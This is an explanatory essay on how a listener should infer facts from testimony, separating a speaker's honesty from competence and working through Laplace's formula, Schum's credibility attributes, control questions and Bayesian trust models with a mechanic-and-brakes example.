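# Inferring the State of the World from Testimony: Honesty, Accuracy and Trust in Reports

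## What does a speaker's answer tell a questioner?

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any statement that a speaker offers to someone else as true, such as a witness's account under oath or a passer-by's directions. People get most of what they know this way, including their own dates of birth, and philosophers, lawyers and economists have all studied how a listener should reason from it. Behind their work is an old worry that a hearer who does not check a report depends on the reliability and sincerity of someone else, often a stranger. Plato and Locke both ranked testimony as an inferior source of belief for this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*.

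A driver asks a mechanic whether his brakes need replacing, and she says that they do. He cannot see the brake pads and would not know how to judge them if he could, so he has to infer their condition from her answer alone.

### From the statement to the brakes

In 1968, the Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman wrote that accepting testimony can rest on "two consecutive inferences to the best explanation". LibreTexts' *Testimony*, a chapter of an open textbook, opens with the passage. Someone who infers to the best explanation compares the hypotheses that would account for an observation and accepts the one that does so best. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that his brakes need replacing. The driver first infers that she said it because she believes it, and then that she believes it because the brakes do need replacing.

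A questioner who infers that a speaker believes her answer, and then that the answer is true, can go wrong at either step. The speaker may have something to gain from saying it, or may have got muddled and said the opposite of what she meant. If she does believe it, she may have hallucinated the event or misremembered it. LibreTexts gives the example of a letter in which a philosopher recommends a friend for a job in psychology. He may have written it because he believes what it says, because he wants his friend to get the job, or because he wants to be rid of a bad colleague. Even if he believes it, he could easily be honestly mistaken. He has watched his friend teach advanced courses but never a large introductory one, he likes the man, and his own training is in philosophy, so he may take stale psychology for original work.

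In the garage example, the mechanic earns money from brake jobs, which bears on whether she believes what she said. Whether she took the wheel off or only glanced through the spokes bears on whether her belief is right. Evidence for one step is often no evidence for the other. A certificate on the wall is a reason to think that she can judge brakes, but it is very little evidence that she says what she thinks. Waterman and Tebben (2016) accordingly hold that judging someone trustworthy typically means judging them both competent and sincere.

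Harman (2018), in *Inferência da melhor explicação*, the Portuguese translation of a 1965 paper, argues that a tally of how often mechanics' statements have turned out true would leave out an essential assumption the driver makes, that the mechanic believes what he says. Suppose an expert makes a slip of the tongue that happens to turn a falsehood into a truth. The hearer now has a true belief from a good source, yet we would not say that he knows. Harman's explanation is that the hearer wrongly assumed the expert was saying what she believed. Without that assumption, the tally cannot explain why the slip matters.

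This argument is about the word "know", and may not matter to a driver who only wants to decide about his brakes. But he also has a practical reason to consider what the mechanics believe, as well as their track record. A track record is a good guide only while the conditions that produced it last. If the garage starts paying its mechanics a commission on parts, their beliefs about brakes will stay as accurate as before, but their statements may become less accurate. A driver who had looked only at their track record would have no reason to expect this change.

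### Four cases

When a mechanic says that the brakes need replacing, she either believes they do or believes they don't, and her belief is either right or wrong.

| Case | What the mechanic believes | The brakes in fact | Her statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | They need replacing | Need replacing | True |
| Honest and mistaken | They need replacing | Are sound | False |
| Lying with a true belief | They are sound | Are sound | False |
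| Lying with a false belief | They are sound | Need replacing | True |

The driver hears the same words in every row. Four terms keep the rows apart:

- **Honesty** is saying what one believes. Many philosophers call this sincerity.
- **Competence** is the tendency of a speaker's beliefs on a subject to be true. It belongs to a subject as much as to a person: someone who is excellent on brakes may be hopeless on tax.
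- **Truthfulness** is saying what is in fact true, whatever one believes.
- **Reliability** is the tendency of a speaker's statements to be true, and it depends on honesty and competence together.

Writers use these terms differently, especially "truthful". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls a statement truthful when its speaker believes it, which is honesty in the list above.

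The Cardiff University blog post *Honesty and Radically Opposing Views* (2021) uses an imaginary member of the Flat Earth Society to distinguish honesty from truth. Samantha believes that the Earth is flat and tells a friend so. She is wrong but honest. On another day, to keep her views secret, she tells the friend that the Earth is round, which is true but dishonest. Two readers objected in the comments that anyone who holds such a view must be ignoring plain evidence, and that lying to oneself is also dishonest. This has some force as a complaint about Samantha's character, but it changes little for a listener who wants to know the shape of the Earth. For him, the result of her self-deception is a false belief that she reports faithfully, so he should count it against her competence.

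Samantha's second answer belongs in the bottom row of the table, if we count her real belief as false. The best-known example of that row comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Fascist guards in the Spanish Civil War ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks that Gris is with his cousins, so he lies and says that Gris is in the cemetery. The guards find Gris there and arrest him. Ibbieta's lie was true only by very bad luck, since Gris could have hidden in many places. With a yes-or-no question, no luck is needed. If a mechanic wrongly thinks the brakes are sound and lies about it, he will say that they are not sound, which is true.

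If the driver believes the mechanic, he will replace brakes that need replacing, and he will be safer for it. Harman (1973), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, holds that reasoning which essentially involves a false conclusion cannot give knowledge, even if its final conclusion is true. On this view, the driver still does not know that the brakes needed replacing, because his reasoning relied on the false conclusion that the mechanic believed what she said. The condition of the brakes did not lead her to say it in the way he supposed. He would also be unwise to take this success as a reason to trust her next time.

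### Lying, misleading and withholding

On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that the person believe it. The statement does not have to be false, which is why Ibbieta counts as a liar. Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to be believed. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated on an exam and tells the dean that he did not. The student knows that the dean punishes only those who admit to cheating, and does not care whether the dean believes him. Carson calls this a lie, but the traditional definition excludes it because the student does not intend the dean to believe him. This disagreement mostly does not matter to a questioner, because both sides agree that the student does not believe what he said, so his belief cannot be inferred from his statement.

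Misleading but true statements are harder to guard against. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from two linguists, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. The mechanic can mislead the driver in the same way if, after finding his brakes sound, she says, "Most cars with this mileage need new brakes." She believes this and it is true, so both of Harman's inferences succeed. The driver goes wrong by making a further inference, from what she said to what she seemed to mean.

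Mary and the mechanic are honest by the narrow definition of honesty, which is saying what one believes. Cardiff University's post uses a wider definition, under which honest people do not intentionally distort the facts as they see them, and neither Mary nor the mechanic meets it. The narrow definition is more useful for inferring what a speaker believes from what they say, but a speaker can satisfy it and still deceive. A questioner can guard against this by asking again, more directly. If the driver asks, "Do these brakes need replacing, yes or no?", the mechanic can deceive him with her answer only by lying.

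Withholding is saying nothing about something the listener would want to know. The mechanic might answer the question about the brakes and keep quiet about a worn tyre. The traditional definition of lying requires a statement, so it excludes lies of omission. But silence can count as a statement when people have agreed beforehand what it will mean. In a 1987 Californian case, the court took a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as the answer "no" and found him guilty of perjury. Otherwise, withholding is at most deception. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes definitions under which withholding becomes deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion. The driver will draw one if he assumes that the mechanic would have mentioned a bad tyre.

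The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for the talk of speakers who make things up to suit their purposes, without caring what is true. A mechanic who tells every customer "yes, they're due" without looking may have no belief about this car's brakes, so none of the four cases fits her. Whether she is lying depends on the definition. Under the traditional definition, she is not, because she does not believe that her statement is false. Carson holds that a statement can be a lie if the speaker merely fails to believe it, and Seana Shiffrin says that people lie when they assert without qualification something they are agnostic about. On any of these definitions, her answer doesn't help the driver learn whether the brakes are due, because she would have said the same thing whatever their state.

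### How asking differs from reading a thermometer

Someone who reads a thermometer makes one inference, from the reading to the temperature of the air. The thermometer may be broken or hanging in the sun, so it can be wrong, much as an incompetent speaker can. It cannot be dishonest, because it has no beliefs for the reading to misrepresent. (If someone has tampered with it, any dishonesty is that person's.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between natural and conventional signs. Women going in and out of a restroom are a natural sign of whom it is for. The word "WOMEN" on the door is a conventional sign, which anyone could hang on any door. Making a statement requires conventional signs.

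The mechanic chooses her answer knowing that a yes will probably mean a paid job and that the driver has no way to check. A thermometer, by contrast, shows the same reading whether or not the person looking at it is about to buy a coat. An old joke, reputedly Sigmund Freud's favourite, shows an extreme case of the difficulty. On a train from Moscow, Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar. He says Pavel really is going to Pinsk, and said so to make him think of Minsk. Pavel chooses his answer based on how he expects Trofim to interpret it, and Trofim interprets it based on what he thinks Pavel expects.

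A speaker's choice of what to say can also help the questioner. A mechanic who learns that the driver is about to tow a caravan over the Alps can warn him of a problem he didn't think to ask about.

### Weighing the explanations

A questioner who has listed the possible explanations for an answer still has to decide among them. *Eyewitness evaluation through inference to the best explanation* (Jellema, 2022) develops Harman's idea into advice for criminal courts. Suppose a witness is recorded as saying that a robber wore a red shirt. The witness may have seen the robber close up and described him accurately. Alternatively, stress may have distorted the witness's memory, the witness may be lying to frame someone, or whoever took the statement may have misunderstood it. Only the first explanation makes it probable that the robber wore red. The more alternatives there are, and the more plausible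 they are, the less reliable the evaluator should consider the report.

Jellema prefers specific stories to general suspicions because specific stories can be tested. "The witness is lying" predicts little, but "the witness is lying about having been at home, because he was at the crime scene" predicts that he left traces there. Similarly, "she is a crook" gives the driver nothing to check, while "she says this to everyone because the garage is short of work" predicts that she would condemn even new brakes.

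Jellema concedes a weakness in this approach, which is that nobody has stated precisely what makes one explanation better than another. Picking the single best explanation can also mislead. Suppose the driver gives a 40% chance to the mechanic's being honest and right, 30% to honest and mistaken, 25% to lying with a true belief and 5% to lying with a false one. "Honest and right" is the most probable explanation, but the two cases in which the brakes need replacing add up to only 45%. Jellema therefore compares all the explanations in which the statement is true with all those in which it is false. David Hume made much the same comparison in the eighteenth century. He wrote that if someone told him a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that the witness should "deceive or be deceived", or that the event had happened.

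Questions like Hume's are about probability, and three terms make them easier to handle. The *prior* is the probability the listener gives a claim before hearing the report. For the driver, it reflects the mileage and perhaps a grinding noise. For a resurrection, it is close to zero, which is why Hume demanded so much of the witness. The *posterior* is the probability the listener gives the claim after hearing the report. The *likelihood ratio* measures the report's contribution, and is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

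Suppose that the mechanic says "replace them" to 90 of every 100 drivers whose brakes need replacing, and to 30 of every 100 whose brakes are sound. The likelihood ratio of her answer is 90 to 30, or 3. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the prior to give the posterior. For the mechanic who tells everybody that their brakes are due, the ratio is 1, so her answer provides no evidence about the brakes, even when it is true. Jellema treats comparing explanations as an efficient but imperfect shortcut to this kind of calculation, and sees no conflict between the two.

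The ratio of 3 does not show what causes the mechanic's 30 wrong answers. She may mistake sound brakes for faulty ones, or she may know they are sound and lie to get the work. The driver doesn't need to know which as long as he asks only about brakes and her circumstances stay the same, but he does once he asks her whether the second-hand car she is selling has ever been in an accident.

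## How much should an answer change the questioner's mind?

The mechanic's likelihood ratio of 3 came from counts of how often she condemns bad brakes and how often she condemns sound ones. Drivers rarely have such counts, but a driver may have some idea of how honest she is and how well she knows brakes, and he can work out a ratio from those.

### One yes-or-no report

Let *c* be the chance that the mechanic's belief about the brakes is true, and *s* the chance that she states what she believes. If she lies, she states the opposite. Her statement is then true in two cases: she is honest and right, which has probability *sc*, or she is lying with a false belief, which has probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*). Adding these gives her reliability:

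*r* = *sc* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)

The French mathematician Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages* (1820), worked through the same four combinations of honesty and error and reached the same formula.

If the brakes need replacing, she says so with probability *r*. If they are sound, she wrongly says they need replacing with probability 1 − *r*. The likelihood ratio of her "yes" is therefore *r*/(1 − *r*). The driver multiplies his prior odds by this ratio to get his posterior odds. If his prior is 0.5, the odds are even, and his posterior is *r*.

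| Honesty (*s*) | Competence (*c*) | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 (*r*) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | any value | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

A mechanic who is 90% honest and 90% competent still says something false almost one time in five. If she lies half the time, her answer provides no evidence, however expert she is, because *r* is 0.5 for every value of *c*. If she lies nine times in ten and knows her trade, her "yes" is good evidence that the brakes are sound. A driver who knows this can learn as much from her as from an honest expert by believing the opposite of what she says.

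Swapping *s* and *c* leaves *r* unchanged, so a very honest mechanic with mediocre judgment can be as reliable as a very skilled one who often lies.

The prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio. *Legal idioms*, a paper on modelling evidence in court, describes a robbed minicab driver who picks out a suspect in an identification parade. Suppose that 99 other young men in the area could have robbed him, so the prior is 1/100, and that the driver would pick out this suspect with probability 0.9 if the suspect were guilty and 0.1 if he were innocent. The likelihood ratio is 9, but the posterior is only 1/12, or about 8%.

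### What the formula takes for granted

Under the formula, the mechanic is equally likely to be right whether the brakes are bad or sound. The statistician Bienaymé, in *Probabilité des jugements et des témoignages* (1838), criticised Laplace for this kind of assumption. He argued that a juror takes special care before writing "yes" on a ballot that condemns someone, and much less before writing "no". Suppose an honest juror votes to convict 80 of every 100 guilty defendants and 5 of every 100 innocent ones. His "guilty" vote favours guilt by a likelihood ratio of 80 to 5, or 16, while his "not guilty" vote favours innocence by only 95 to 20, or 4.75, so no single *r* fits both answers. Using the two rates separately fixes this and also handles lies that run in one direction, but the questioner then has to estimate two numbers for each speaker.

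The formula also assumes that lying is independent of error. Suppose that *s* and *c* are both 0.9, but the mechanic lies only when her belief is true. She is then honest and right 80% of the time, and none of her lies are accidentally true, so *r* is 0.80, slightly less than the 0.82 the formula gives. If she instead lied exactly when she was mistaken, which would be strange but is consistent with the same *s* and *c*, everything she said would be true and *r* would be 1.

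Finally, the driver's question has only two possible answers, so a liar has only one false answer to give. *Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies*, a chapter of Laplace's *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, shows how much this matters. A witness who never makes mistakes but lies one time in ten reports that number 79 came out of an urn holding 1,000 numbers. The prior is 1/1,000 and the posterior is 9/10. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness reports that the white ball came out, the prior is again 1/1,000, but the posterior is 9/1,008, less than 1%. The posteriors differ because a witness lying about the number has 999 false ones to choose from and would hardly ever pick 79, while a witness lying about a black ball can only say "white".

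So a specific answer to an open question can be far stronger evidence than a "yes", as long as nothing draws liars towards that answer. If the witness had a bet on 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine, Laplace's posterior would drop from 90% to 7.5%. With more than two possible answers, a habitual liar's word also doesn't always count against what he says. When the urn holds three numbers, a witness who lies six times in ten still raises the probability of the number he names from 1/3 to 0.4.

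### When the speaker's honesty is unknown

Suppose the driver is confident that the mechanic's competence is 0.9 but has no idea how honest she is. Then *r* = 0.1 + 0.8*s*, which ranges from 0.1 if she always lies to 0.9 if she never does. From a prior of 0.5, his posterior could be anywhere in that range.

He might try to be neutral by treating every value of *s* as equally likely. The averages of *s* and *r* are then both 0.5, and her answer does not change his mind at all. Only the averages matter, because *r* is a linear function of *s*. So a driver who takes her "yes" as a reason to replace the brakes is already assuming that she is more likely than not to say what she believes. He can't get this assumption from her answer. It has to come from what he knows about her or about people in general, or from some right to presume honesty.

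This result assumes that liars state the opposite of what they believe. *Legal idioms* instead models an unreliable witness as someone whose report does not depend on the facts. If a dishonest mechanic says "yes" or "no" at random, *r* runs from 0.5 to 0.9. Treating every *s* as equally likely then gives an average of 0.7 and a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, so her answer is weak evidence even to a driver who knows nothing about her honesty. Random answers are a reasonable model of someone who talks without caring what is true, but a poor model of someone who knows the truth and misleads the listener to keep it secret.

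### Schum's three questions

David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, spent more than three decades studying how conclusions should depend on the credibility of sources. Schum (1989), in *Knowledge, probability, and credibility*, treats judging a source's credibility as a "cascaded" inference, meaning a chain in which the conclusion of each step is the evidence for the next. He divided credibility into three attributes. The blog post *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* sets out the question that tests each:

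- **Veracity:** does the witness believe what he said?
- **Objectivity:** did his senses give him evidence for that belief, or does he believe it because he wanted or expected it to be true?
- **Observational sensitivity:** was the evidence of his senses accurate?

Veracity corresponds to honesty in the four cases. The other two questions split competence into two parts, which need different checks. A football supporter who is certain that the other side committed a foul may have excellent eyesight and may have looked straight at the tackle. Testing his eyes would not help us assess his claim, but finding out which team he supports might.

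Schum (1999), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, describes how he and the statistician Jay Kadane analyzed the evidence against Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts court convicted of murder in 1921. A factory worker named Peiser testified that he heard shots, looked out of a window and saw Sacco. A colleague testified that when the shooting started, several workers, including Peiser, dived under a workbench. If Peiser was under a workbench, he could not have seen the street, so the colleague's testimony weakens Peiser's even though it is no evidence about who fired.

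Schum calls evidence about the strength of other evidence *ancillary*. Of the 395 items that he and Kadane considered, 231 were ancillary. Nobody can rerun the robbery to count how often Peiser would wrongly name Sacco, so in Schum's view we must judge that probability from the ancillary evidence. Two careful people could still reach different estimates.

*Assessing the Believability of Evidence* (Tecuci, Schum and colleagues, 2016) warns that intelligence analysts often mistake an informant's competence for evidence of his credibility.

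A witness can also be biased without lying. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), borrow a distinction from the psychology of perception between how well a witness can tell what happened and how readily he reports it. Suppose one witness sees poorly and is reluctant to accuse anyone. He names a man in 30% of cases where the man was there and 3% of cases where he was not. Another witness sees very well but is eager to accuse, and his figures are 99% and 10%. The first witness's reluctance makes up for his poor eyesight, so an accusation from either is about equally strong evidence, with likelihood ratios of 10 and 9.9.

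### Is a chain as weak as its weakest link?

Schum claimed that a chain of reasoning can't be any stronger than its weakest link. The formula for *r* provides a test, because it can be rearranged as:

2*r* − 1 = (2*s* − 1)(2*c* − 1)

Each bracket measures how far a link is from a coin toss, with 0 for a coin toss, 1 for a link that is always right, and a negative value for a link that is wrong more often than right. Neither bracket can be larger than 1 if we ignore its sign, so their product can't be larger than the smaller of the two. In the mechanic's case, then, *r* is never further from 0.5 than whichever of *s* and *c* is closer to 0.5, as Schum claimed.

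But a chain is usually weaker than its weakest link, so it would be a mistake to use the claim to calculate the chain's strength. If each of Schum's three attributes holds with probability 0.9, and each failure reverses the answer, the report is true with probability 0.76. Laplace applied the same multiplication to a story that passes from person to person. As the chain grows, the probability falls back towards the prior. If a story begins with even odds and ten people each pass it on correctly nine times in ten, its final probability is only about 0.55.

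The claim can fail when the links depend on each other. The mechanic whose lies all coincided with her mistakes had two links of 0.9, yet her reports were always right. Schum and Martin limit the claim to chains in which each step depends only on the step directly above it. They also describe more realistic exceptions. A witness who says "I don't remember" may really not remember, in which case his answer is worthless as evidence. But if other facts suggest that he is hiding something, his evasion can be stronger evidence than certain knowledge of the event he was asked about, because the questioner also learns from his behaviour.

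Dependence can even make testimony count against the conclusion it seems to support. Suppose a robber's friend testifies that another man was at the scene. His testimony may make it more probable that the man was there, and being there counts towards guilt. But the friend has far more reason to say this if the man is innocent and the real robber needs a scapegoat. The testimony could then count in the man's favour, even though each step seemed to point to his guilt.

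### Combining several reports

If two speakers' reports are independent, meaning that only the truth of the claim connects them, the questioner multiplies their likelihood ratios. Two mechanics with *r* = 0.82 who both say "replace them" give a combined ratio of about 21, which raises the probability from a prior of 0.5 to 0.95. If equally reliable speakers disagree about a yes-or-no question, each "no" cancels one "yes". Laplace showed that seven witnesses for a claim and four against it support it as strongly as three for it and none against.

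Agreement on a specific answer is even stronger evidence. In another of Laplace's examples, one witness tells the truth nine times in ten and another seven times in ten, and both report that number 2 was drawn from an urn. The posterior probability that they are right is 21/22 if the urn holds two numbers. It rises to 2,079/2,080 if the urn holds a hundred, because two liars who have not spoken to each other would rarely choose the same false number.

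Laplace noted that this advantage shrinks if the liars can hear each other. If each still decides separately whether to lie, but they agree on the number when both do, the posterior in the urn of a hundred falls from 2,079/2,080 to 21/22. The gain from having so many possible answers disappears. If the second witness simply repeats whatever the first one says, his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing.

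Even honest reports may not be independent. Two mechanics may both have read the same mistaken service bulletin, or one may have looked at the other's notes. If there is a 50% chance that the second mechanic just repeated the first one's verdict, the likelihood ratio of her report drops from 4.6 to about 1.5. A questioner with one good report may therefore learn more from a speaker with a separate source than from several who agree but may share the first speaker's source.

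When witnesses report a fact that is only a clue, their testimony is also limited by the strength of that clue. Suppose a guilty man was certainly at the scene, and an innocent man had a 20% chance of being there. Proof of the suspect's presence would have a likelihood ratio of 5 for guilt, so no number of witnesses to his presence can give a higher ratio. If each witness reports his presence with probability 0.9 when he was there and 0.1 when he was not, the first gives a ratio of about 3.5. A second, independent witness raises it only to about 4.8. Schum makes this point about Wade, a witness who said he saw a man who looked like Sacco. Wade's testimony would have added nothing if another witness, Peiser, had been perfectly credible.

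People often overlook that a second witness's report can be partly redundant when it repeats the first's. Schum and Martin had 20 people weigh the evidence in an invented case that included four pairs of witnesses. The two witnesses in each pair told the same story and seemed about equally credible. When participants judged each testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness roughly the same weight as the first. When they instead judged the individual steps in the reasoning, and the researchers combined those judgments by formula, the second witness got only about a sixth to two-thirds of the first's weight. The study was small and the evidence was made up, but it suggests that participants understood why the second report was partly redundant and overlooked this when they had to judge everything at once.

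### Asking why the witness spoke

A questioner who uses the formula needs values for *s* and *c*, and general rates are often a poor guide to them. The questioner can instead start by comparing explanations of why the witness said something, which Jellema calls testimonial inference to the best explanation. In an example Jellema takes from the philosopher Douglas Walton, two police officers confirm a suspect's alibi. Police officers on duty may seldom lie, but a specific account of what these two wanted and the situation they were in could show that they did. The general rate would have given the questioner no reason to look for such an account.

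Looking for explanations also helps a questioner notice when reports are not independent. Someone who asks why two witnesses gave the same account will probably consider that they talked beforehand, and can check whether they met. If he asks only how reliable each witness is, he may multiply their ratios without considering this. Jellema also argues that comparing explanations protects against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly what supports one's current view, because it makes the evaluator consider both that the witness is reliable and that he is not.

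With this approach, a vivid account of why a witness lied may persuade people for the wrong reasons, even though a detailed story can't be more probable than the vague claim it fills in. The arithmetic helps with this, since the questioner has to estimate how probable the story was before the witness spoke. It doesn't help much if the true explanation is one that nobody thought of.

A single figure for reliability can hide why a witness's statement is unreliable, as in an English robbery case discussed in *Legal idioms*. The suspect's grandmother said that he had been at home with her, but under cross-examination she could not say which night she meant. She may have lied because she knew he had gone out, lied to protect him even though she believed he was innocent, or muddled her dates. The first explanation would count heavily against him, but the last would barely change the case. The jury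 convicted him, and the appeal court quashed the conviction because the judge had not told the jury that a false alibi does not automatically imply guilt.

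## How can a questioner tell a dishonest speaker from a mistaken one?

Even if the jury in the English robbery case had been certain that the grandmother's alibi was false, they would still have had to work out whether she had lied or mixed up her dates. They could not have learned this from even a long record of her past statements, each marked true or false.

Suppose a mechanic named Nina states what she believes only 60% of the time, but 90% of her beliefs about brakes are true. Another mechanic, Vera, does so 90% of the time, but only 60% of her beliefs about brakes are true. In the formula 2*r* − 1 = (2*s* − 1)(2*c* − 1), the right-hand side is 0.16 for both, so each is right 58% of the time. A driver could collect 10,000 answers from each and still not know which one lies more often. A mechanic who never lies but whose beliefs are true only 58% of the time would have the same record,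 as would one whose honesty and competence are both 0.7.

The difference matters if their circumstances change. If the garage stopped paying commission and both women became completely honest, Nina would be right 90% of the time and Vera only 60%.

Even if nearly all of the mechanic's false statements lead to unnecessary repairs, the driver can't tell from this pattern whether her interests are affecting her beliefs or only her statements. He will suspect lying, but a mechanic who hopes for work may sincerely see wear that isn't there. Schum's question about objectivity covers this possibility.

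### Control questions

The driver can do better by asking questions that Nina must know the answer to. This sets her competence, one of the two unknowns, to 1, so a false answer is a lie (or a slip of the tongue). For example, he could put a chalk mark across a wheel nut before leaving the car, and ask her afterwards whether she took the wheel off.

Suppose that 60% of her answers to such questions are true. Her honesty, *s*, is then 0.6. Since she is right 58% of the time overall, the formula becomes 0.16 = 0.2 × (2*c* − 1), which gives a competence, *c*, of 0.9. Vera would answer 90% of the same questions truthfully, and the formula would give her a competence of 0.6.

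He can also ask questions that Nina has no motive to answer falsely. He might ask her about the brakes of a car that a garage in another city is going to repair. If 90% of those answers are true, her competence is 0.9, and the formula gives *s* = 0.6 for the answers that could earn her money. This control is less secure, because she may take less care when she has nothing to gain, and she may have a motive he hasn't thought of, such as discrediting the other garage.

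Both calculations are sensitive to chance. If the 60% came from 100 must-know questions, Nina's honesty could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. An honesty of 0.7 gives a competence of 0.7, while an honesty below 0.58 gives a competence above 1, which is impossible. So even if the 58% is exact, the driver learns only that Nina's beliefs are probably right at least 70% of the time. For Vera, 100 questions would put honesty between about 0.84 and 0.96, and competence between 0.59 and 0.62. Nina's competence is harder to measure because she lies almost half the time, and if she lied exactly half the time, no number of questions would reveal it.

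Behaviour can also reveal what a speaker believes. If Nina says the brakes are worn but thinks they are sound, she will be reluctant to bet more than her profit from the job that an independent inspector will find them worn. If Vera is honestly mistaken, she should be willing to take the same bet, and she will lose. A refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance, because an honest mechanic may be unsure or dislike gambling. The driver could also find out what each woman does when the brake pads on her own car are equally thin.

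### Honesty only where answers can be checked

A must-know question is useful only if the questioner can check the answer, but the speaker may realise that it can be checked. Suppose Nina notices the chalk mark and always tells the truth about the wheel, but doesn't expect the driver to get a second opinion on the brakes. All her must-know answers are true, and her answers about brakes are still right 58% of the time. The driver calculates that *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.58, and so mistakes a dishonest expert for someone honest but incompetent. An employer who made the same mistake would give her training she doesn't need.

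If Nina can recognise every check, the driver is worse off. She answers honestly whenever he can find out the truth, so he sees a perfect score on the must-know questions and 90% on the brakes. He expects 90% of her other answers to be true, but only 58% are. He can't discover this from the record, because it includes only the answers he can check.

The questioner can make this harder for the speaker by choosing at random which answers to check, after she has given them. If she knows he does this, she may lie less, so he will be measuring how honest she is when she might be caught. He can use that figure while he keeps checking, but it may not apply after he stops.

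### Judging the claim and the speaker together

Control questions depend on someone eventually learning the truth. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls trust that rests on such checks *outcome-based*. Researchers can measure the reliability of a pregnancy test this way, by comparing its results with what happens later. But often the questioner never learns whether testimony was true. He can instead form *belief-based* trust, by judging the speaker on how well her statements fit what he already believes. If a stranger tells him that the Earth is flat, he may find the claim very slightly more probable than before and trust the stranger much less.

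In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of how a questioner judges a source. In their model, a source is either perfect, and always reports the truth, or a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The questioner doesn't know which kind he is dealing with, so each report changes both his belief in the claim and his trust, meaning the probability he assigns to the source being perfect.

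Suppose that the claim has a prior of 0.1, the questioner's trust is 0.5, and a randomiser affirms a claim half the time. We can picture 200 such sources, 100 of each type:

- Of the 100 perfect sources, 10 are reporting on a true claim, and those 10 affirm it.
- Of the 100 randomisers, 50 affirm the claim, and it is true in only 5 of those cases.

In total, 60 sources affirm the claim. It is true in 15 of these cases, so the questioner's belief rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Only 10 of the 60 sources are perfect, so his trust falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. In general, an affirmation lowers trust whenever the claim's prior probability is lower than the chance that a randomiser would affirm it.

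If a second, independent source makes the same claim, belief in the claim rises to 0.5 and trust in the first source recovers to 0.33. A third brings belief to 0.75 and trust in the first source back to 0.5. After a fourth, trust in the first source is higher than it was at the start, even though that source has said nothing more.

Trust in this model combines honesty and competence, since a source who answers at random could be a bullshitter or incompetent. *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) describes an extension that gives expertise and trustworthiness separate probabilities. Suppose that a source reports the truth only if she is both honest and expert, and otherwise answers at random. The questioner thinks there is a 60% chance that she is honest and a 90% chance that she is expert. She then affirms a claim that he had given a 10% chance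 of being true. His probability that she is honest falls from 60% to 30%, but his probability that she is expert falls only from 90% to 82%. If the two starting figures were swapped, the results would be swapped too. So a surprising statement mostly lowers his confidence in whichever quality he already doubted more, and gives him little help in working out whether she is lying or mistaken.

### Allowing for liars

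Bovens and Hartmann's basic model has no place for someone who knows the truth and states the opposite. The philosopher Erik Olsson and his colleague Staffan Angere developed a model that does. A source's reliability can be any number from 0, for someone whose statements are always false, to 1, for someone whose statements are always true. The questioner spreads his probability over this whole range. If *P* is his belief in a claim and *t* is his average estimate of the source's reliability, his belief after she affirms the claim is:

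*tP* / (*tP* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *P*))

This is Bayes' rule with *t* in place of *r*. He then reconsiders each possible reliability *x*, multiplying its probability by *xP* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *P*), which is the chance that a source of that reliability would have affirmed the claim. (He rescales the results so that they add up to 1.)

Suppose a questioner's average trust in a source is 2/3, and the probability he gives each level of reliability is proportional to that level. The source tells him three times that a claim is true, and he initially gives the claim a probability of 0.1. Her first report raises his belief to 0.18 but lowers his trust to 0.55. Her second raises his belief to 0.21 but lowers his trust to 0.47. He now thinks she is more likely to say something false than something true, so her third report lowers his belief to 0.19.

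This fall comes from a shortcut in the model. The questioner stores his belief and his trust as separate figures after each report, and so loses track of the fact that if the claim is true, the source has been right every time. Someone who kept track of this connection would reach 0.31 after the third report. The shortcut also makes the result depend on the order of the reports. For these reasons, von Sydow and colleagues describe Olsson's simulated questioners as "naive Bayesian agents".

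In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source who affirms a claim three times raises belief in it from 0.1 to 0.5, because a source answering at random would probably have changed her answer. This is hardly realistic, since a competent liar sticks to her story. If a source contradicts herself even once about the same claim, the model implies that she is certainly answering at random, because a perfect source could not contradict herself. In Olsson's model, she could still be someone who is usually right.

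### Can trust be built from nothing?

If a questioner uses Olsson's model and starts at 0.5 for both belief and trust, no number of reports will change either figure. With the same starting figures, a single report raises his belief to 0.75 in Bovens and Hartmann's model, but only because the model assumes that nobody systematically lies. His trust stays at 0.5. Neither model therefore lets him establish that a source is trustworthy if he starts with no relevant knowledge.

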